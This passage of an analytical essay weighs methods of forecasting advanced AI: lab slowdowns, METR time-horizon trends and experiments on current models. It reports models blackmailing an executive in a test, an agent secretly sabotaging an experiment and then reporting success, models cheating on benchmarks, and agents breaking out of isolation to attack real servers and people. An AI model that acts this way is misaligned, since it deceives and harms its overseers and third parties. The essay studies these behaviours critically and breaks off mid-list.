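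OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work twice after its AI agents escaped their restrictions. It suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A lab that always did better by racing would not have stopped. But in models of AI races, a lab may also slow down when it would bear enough of the danger itself, and OpenAI paused after its own systems had caused trouble.

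On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities, and the heads of the rival labs OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The essay and endorsements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had rejected similar proposals in 2023. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he changed his mind because current systems give much more evidence of what they can do and how they fail. His estimate of the risk rose, and in the two-lab example such a rise can move a player from the first row to the second.

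Labs in the second row would stop racing if their expectations changed, but labs in the first row would endorse a slower pace and then break it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept launching products in the first days of October. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because a company can sell a cheaper model without developing a more capable one. Governments were less receptive to Amodei's call. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

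The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make the labs safer. If every lab in the model spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the labs would use some of the added safety to race harder. The same spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4 percent.

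On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continued. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make its successors more capable, and that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

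The delay may have hurt Anthropic's chances very little, though it looks like the unilateral restraint that the prisoner's dilemma rules out. By Gan's formula, a lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 31 percent if it falls six weeks behind two equal rivals. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead from theft, so the company would gain something even if it cared only about winning.

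Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a delay that rivals can't observe gives them no reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each firm being able to see what the other is doing.

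Amodei wants Congress to write a slower pace into law, which he calls the only way to make every company comply. Developers may not be legally free to agree on a slowdown themselves. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, a lawsuit in federal court in Northern California claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, citing the July statement and the endorsements of September 12. If the court rules against the companies, a joint slowdown would carry a legal penalty that none of these models includes, and labs that would otherwise slow down might have to race.

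## Extrapolating AI's own measured trends

How far a six-week pause sets an AI lab back depends on how much AI improves in six weeks. Measurements of past models might provide an estimate, which game theory can't. A forecaster can plot each model's measured capability against its release date, fit a curve and extend it. This uses only observations of AI systems, so both loose and moderate rejection allow it.

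The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In January, METR (2026) released a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times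 for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* and *β* take the values that best fit the model's record. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The other number, *β*, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 1, a model would succeed on 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) put *h* for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its real curve is much flatter than this example, and its 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes.

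A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and the AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

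| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

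All the figures except those in the last row date from January. In March METR corrected a modeling mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to about 25%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to a month of work. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR published three estimates of it in January, each fitted to models from a different period.

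| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Month-long horizon reached | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years | February 2028 | about 160 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years | June 2027 | about 570 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | January 2027 | about 3,600 hours |

By early 2028, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20, even though the rows differ only in the year the data starts. A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so a few unusually good releases can look like a lasting acceleration.

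The long window did badly in its most recent test. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours with ten months left in the year.

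The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 on the new set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The starting point is less of a problem. If the 12-hour estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is wider than that, from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, this puts the month-long horizon between half a year and 1.8 years away. For a model that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, the starting point is 70 minutes, so reaching a month takes 7.2 doublings, or about 2.6 years.

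### Where the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. None of its 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five took people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer and estimated how long the others would take. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

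When few long tasks constrain the curve, results on very short ones can shift it. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though this record is better than the real one. This happened because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there flatten the fit, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length. METR also found that the horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes when it excluded tasks whose text is public. Allowing for errors in the human times might reduce the horizon by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

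Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Depending on the scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore either 3.9 doublings short of a working month or well past it. METR considers none of these figures robust.

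METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and presents evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work involved in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

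### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It uses the whole pattern of results to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Teachers could similarly compare two students who sat different exams, provided enough other students had sat both. Epoch AI can therefore add harder tests once the best models have mastered the old ones. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that the scores are harder to interpret, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to an outside unit such as an hour of human work.

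The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated recent growth at about 15 points a year using data up to December 2025, and at 14 using data up to September 2026, so the trend changed little as new models arrived. The estimate still depends on the period used, because Epoch AI found that the score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

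The two measures roughly agree on the current pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, growth of 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months. This is close to METR's 131 days, though partly because the rule was fitted to METR's own models.

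A steady rise on the index doesn't show that AI is improving steadily. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such claims need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. By the rule of thumb, each 15-point gain on Epoch's index multiplies the time horizon by eight, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

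The pace also depends on whether the forecaster includes models that companies haven't released. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. Outsiders can't check METR's finding properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

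### Induction within one domain

Defenders of extrapolation can argue that it is a different kind of reasoning from analogy. The time-horizon forecast goes from some AI models to later ones. A handful of companies build these models by similar methods, and METR tests them on the same tasks, so the forecast depends much less than the chimpanzee argument on judging which differences matter. Its predictions can also fail within months, as Cotra's did, whereas a comparison with apes won't be tested until advanced AI exists.

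This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle whether the trend will continue. In Norton's account, an induction needs a fact that supports it, and it isn't enough that the data and the forecast are both about AI. "Time horizon" is also a new term, so it lacks the record of successful predictions that Goodman wanted from a projectible predicate.

The way AI agents fail may support extrapolation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often fail more because they can't string together long sequences of actions than because they lack the skill for any single step. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage,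 so halving it at regular intervals would make that length grow exponentially.

METR's data don't fit this simple account. Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, so if the account were complete, its 80 percent horizon would be nearly 4 hours, but it is about 70 minutes. Even if the account were right, it wouldn't explain why the error rate should keep halving. Whether it does depends on what developers put in, including computing power, which may be limited by the supply of electricity and chips. In its Anthropic investigation, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

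The cause of AI's progress may justify extending the trend only for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's summary attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. This method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If the summary is right, we have better grounds for extending the trend in programming than for assuming that judgment will improve in the same way.

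### Human hours and real work

A time horizon compares AI with people, so it may contain a hidden analogy. Without the human comparison, the models' passes and failures would still show that later models do better, but they wouldn't show that passing harder tests means a model can do a month of work. That inference assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. METR found that human time strongly predicted a model's success, which supports the assumption within the range of tasks it measured. No such measurement supported it for tasks lasting a month.

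Even within the range, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

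Other critics object to the data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the contrived tasks and the very small, biased sample of human testers. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60 percent of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

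METR has conceded much of this. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the method wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, though he still believes the core results. METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since its testers lack the background an employee would have on each task. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. It also expects horizons to differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving, and METR reports similar exponential trends there but very different absolute horizons.

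The most serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam compares METR's trend with what Google and OpenAI have disclosed about their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from Epoch index scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR had already observed that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

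The real-world data look less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are succeeding at more ambitious work while still making mistakes on small jobs. METR expected the trends at 50 and 80 percent success to be similar, but at OpenAI they may not be.

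### Choosing the shape of the curve

A forecaster also has to decide what kind of curve to draw. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. It did not fit an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

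This is a good reason to avoid estimating the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Suppose the horizon follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours, so it never reaches a working month. When the horizon is 12 hours, growth has slowed by only 12 percent, which is too little to detect in estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Milder departures from the exponential matter less at first. The table starts with a 12-hour horizon and a doubling time of 131 days, and each doubling then takes 10 percent less or 10 percent more time than the one before. Ten doublings bring the horizon to about 12,000 hours, or six working years.

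| Time each new doubling takes | 3.8 doublings (one working month) | 10 doublings (six working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less than the last | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| The same | 1.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 percent more than the last | 1.6 years | 5.7 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 years, so the model could then complete a task of any length. That may be less absurd than it sounds, because a worker who can plan, check and correct a ten-year project might not find a twenty-year one any harder.

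People who expect the exponential to last for many more doublings often mention Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* made this comparison, but they point out that the time horizon is a statistical estimate, while Moore's law concerns a physical quantity. The comparison has a more basic problem for someone who rejects precedents. Transistor counts show that an exponential can last for decades, but the cruising speed of airliners also rose for decades and then stopped rising in the 1960s. Choosing between chips and airliners is a dispute over reference classes, and moderate rejection excludes both. Without them, the forecaster can still extend METR's line by three or four doublings, where the shape of the curve matters less than the data window, but she has no basis in the record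 for choosing which row of the table to use for ten.

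## Experimenting on current systems to learn about later ones

METR's trend line can be used to estimate how long a task a future model could finish, but not to predict what that model would do if it learned that its operators planned to replace it. Researchers can put a current model in that situation and record what it does. Moderate rejection allows such experiments.

The result of such an experiment is a count of how often one version of one model did something in one scenario, with one wording of the instructions. Applying that result to advanced AI takes two inferences, from the scenario to the model's ordinary use and from this model to models that nobody has built yet. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) also distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do without instructions. A single run can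 show that a model can deceive someone, but showing how often it will takes many runs under realistic conditions.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) reports tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email agent at a fictional company, instructed to serve American interests. From the company's emails, it learned that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that a new model would replace it that day, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail Kyle. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model.

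| Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96%; Sonnet 3.7: 65%; Opus 3: 51%; Haiku 3.5: 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 96%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 80%; GPT-4.5 Preview: 67%; GPT-4o: 15% |
| Others | Grok 3 Beta: 80%; DeepSeek-R1: 79%; Qwen3-235B: 9%; Llama 4 Maverick: about 0% |

Anthropic also varied the two pressures separately. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over strategy alone was enough to bring out harmful behavior in some models. When Anthropic removed both, no model misbehaved. These comparisons are good evidence about what caused the behavior in the scenario, which a single alarming transcript could not provide.

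The blackmail experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments offer more alternatives. So the 96 percent blackmail rate does not estimate how often Claude Opus 4 would blackmail an actual employer. The low rates are no safer to generalize, since a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from about 0 to 12 percent.

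### Sabotage in a simulated laboratory

Some of the same researchers ran new scenarios a year later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model works as a research agent at an AI company. The model has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader has overruled it, restricted where it can post and scheduled the experiment for that night.

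In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so that the run finished normally but changed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about the data. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 runs combined, though most of them sometimes blocked the experiment and told the team.

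With only 20 runs per model, the measured rates are imprecise. Eleven out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent, and a model that never sabotaged the experiment might still do so up to 16 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models. They had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one mostly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the absence of failures in another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would fail. Anthropic has said elsewhere that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

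### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's own simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people will install. The table combines counts from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* with percentages from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

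| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: share of runs in which the model completed an attack nobody had asked for | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two results are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI replayed everyday work, in which serious misbehavior is rare for both models. AISI gave the model a hacking task and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Even OpenAI's results were mixed, since Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Neither table row shows how "aligned" Astra is in general, and the two rows suggest opposite conclusions about whether the next model will be better or worse.

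### Incidents on the real internet

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved as models did in its blackmail test. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had harmed real people or organizations in several cases. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that gives a model broad control over a computer. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is fairly close to the blackmail test, because the agent used a person's reputation as leverage, but nobody had designed the situation to leave it no other choice.

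In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, the 58 percent participation rate comes from one event, not 1,200 separate trials.

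AISI then found a similar problem in its own testing. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions. The programmer Simon Willison found the incident entirely unsurprising, because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their developers' cyber filters.

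These incidents show that models can misbehave outside fictional scenarios. But the Hugging Face and AISI incidents both began with a hacking test, so they are poor evidence about an agent that handles invoices. They also provide little evidence about self-preservation. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that its agent persistently pursued its assigned objective, and METR gives a similar account of the Hugging Face attack. The incidents support the more modest claim that capable agents sometimes pursue an assigned goal by means their operators never allowed.

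### The comparison with apes that learned signs

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think much of the research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to Washoe, a young chimpanzee. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many expected to talk with apes soon. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after he published.

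Summerfield and colleagues make four charges against the AI research:

- **Anecdotes.** People often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.
- **Missing controls.** One paper showed that models answer badly when someone instructs them to hide dangerous knowledge. That is also what we would see if models simply follow instructions.
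- **Unclear theory.** A model that receives two conflicting instructions may waver between them. If one instruction is to shut down, people report that AI resists shutdown. If the instructions concerned which of two desserts to recommend, nobody would be alarmed.
- **Human vocabulary.** Researchers write that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming", although a model can play many roles. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown us how he behaves at home.

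This critique draws an analogy, so we can check it in the same way as the argument from chimpanzees to AI. If we remove Washoe and Nim, all four charges remain, because they rest on ordinary principles of experimental design and on facts about particular AI papers. We lose only the suggestion that the field will end as ape-language research did. The history of bee research also weakens that suggestion. Karl von Frisch claimed that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Critics objected that his experiments lacked controls, but later experiments with better controls supported his claim. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they grant that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems' abilities are growing quickly and chimpanzees' are not.

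The criticism about vocabulary is a check for hidden analogies. The dessert example replaces a menacing story with a dull one that has the same structure, so we can see whether our conclusion changes. If it does, we based the conclusion on what shutdown means to us rather than on what the model did.

Researchers who run these tests accept much of the criticism, with two reservations. First, one clear counterexample refutes a developer's claim that its model never does something, with no need for a control group. Second, they think the actor example supports using mentalistic words, because people who use an AI product mostly meet one role, the helpful assistant, and it makes sense to ask what that character tends to want and do. Both replies seem right but limited. A counterexample doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, and the habits of the assistant role in today's models are evidence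 about later ones only if later training produces a similar character.

### Steinhardt's anchors

Even a flawless experiment on current models would require an inference about later ones. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) describes the starting points, or "anchors," that people use to make this inference. Engineers usually extrapolate from current systems. Others start from humans and expect future models to gain the human abilities that current models lack. Philosophers often start from a thought experiment about a perfect optimizer, such as Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories.

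Steinhardt thinks each anchor is misleading on its own. Current systems lack abilities that later ones will have. Comparisons with humans are intuitively persuasive, but their track record is mixed at best. The perfect optimizer leaves out nearly everything we know about neural networks, including their tendency to generalize in natural ways. In *Anchor weights for ML*, he gave each anchor a rough weight, which we can compare with what moderate rejection allows.

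| Anchor | Weight | Under moderate rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | Allowed |
| Complex systems, such as brains, economies and ecosystems | 3 | Only the mathematics |
| Thought experiments | 2 | Allowed, if no premise hides an analogy |
| Evolution, the economy, humans, corporations, biological systems and animals | 1.7 together | Excluded |

A moderate reasoner keeps anchors with 6 of the 10.7 points and gives current systems twice the weight of thought experiments. That isn't a large loss, since Steinhardt put only 0.3 on humans. But he defines an anchor as a reference class "broadly analogous" to future systems, and he counts current models as anchors. On his account, an experimenter who generalizes from Claude Opus 4 to its distant successors is also reasoning by analogy, though from a much closer case.

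### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Steinhardt's main reason for distrusting current systems as a guide to later ones is emergence, meaning qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale. He borrowed the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay *More Is Different* argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways the parts do not. Steinhardt counted four such breaks from earlier trends in machine learning, around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021. Somebody who trusts trends should therefore notice that these breaks have become more frequent, though Steinhardt admitted that his list might favor recent and striking cases.

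*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews the dispute over emergent abilities. A 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that small models lack and large models have, so extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted them. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. A later study found that some of these jumps disappear when researchers measure success on a continuous scale.

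If every answer has four digits and a model gets each digit right independently, the scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right. Digit accuracy then rises by about 19 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and 11 between the last two, so it makes no sudden leap. The scores jump because a sum is right only if all four digits are.

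Other studies doubt that this explanation covers every case. Even where it does, it helps a forecaster only if she was already tracking the continuous measure and knew what level of it would matter. Someone who wants correct invoices needs the entire sum to be right, and models did go from almost never getting sums right to usually getting them right. Krakauer and colleagues think the debate should not be about suddenness, and would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network reorganizes itself internally in a way that allows a new, simpler description of what it does. That suggests experimenters could look inside models for such a reorganization as well as plot their scores.

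PulseAugur's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* summarizes a later post in which Steinhardt tried to predict which abilities will emerge. He expects models to develop any ability that would improve their score in training, and to replace simple rules of thumb with more complex ones as they grow. He worried about deception in particular because a model rated by a human supervisor can raise its score by deceiving that supervisor. This argument uses no precedent from outside AI, and it gives a reason to test for behavior that current models rarely show.

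### When one model is a guide to the next

Norton would ask what fact makes later models like today's. One such fact is that developers build successive models as neural networks of similar design and train them on much the same human text. In the blackmail test, models from every developer tested behaved harmfully, which suggests a shared cause rather than one company's mistake.

The blackmail rates, however, ranged from about 0 to 96 percent among models in use at the same time, and from 10 to 96 percent among Anthropic's models alone. A property that varies this much between close relatives is more like the melting point of wax, which differs from sample to sample, than that of bismuth. The rates also change when developers learn of the behavior. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so anyone who had extrapolated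 the 96 percent to later Claude models would have been wrong.

Greater ability in later systems also weakens the inference. A model that can't break into a server can't show whether it would, so a clean record from weak models is no evidence about that choice. Such a record also can't rule out that AI systems obey only until they can escape control. Steinhardt suggests that future agents may do most of their learning while they work rather than during training. The results of an experiment on a freshly trained model would then no longer apply after the model had worked for a few months.

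### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes experiments harder to interpret as models improve. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had to judge whether its situation was real before acting. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its tests of Astra.

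Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 percent of situations it takes to be real and in 5 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a fifth of all tests, researchers will measure misbehavior in 33 percent of test runs. If its successor has the same habits but recognizes nine tests in ten, they will measure 8.5 percent. The successor would look far safer, even though it would behave the same in real use.

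The effect need not run in this direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a similar rate. Lynch and colleagues still find it striking that the only model that often sabotaged in secret was also the one that most often suspected a test. They chose their main transcripts from runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but admit that it could have suspected a test without saying so. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model may be able to tell transcripts of tests from those of real conversations without applying the distinction to its own situation.

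### Predicting the next model in advance

Experimenters can test the step to later models directly, at least over short distances, by making predictions that could fail:

1. They write a set of scenarios before the next model exists, and keep them secret so that developers can't train against them.
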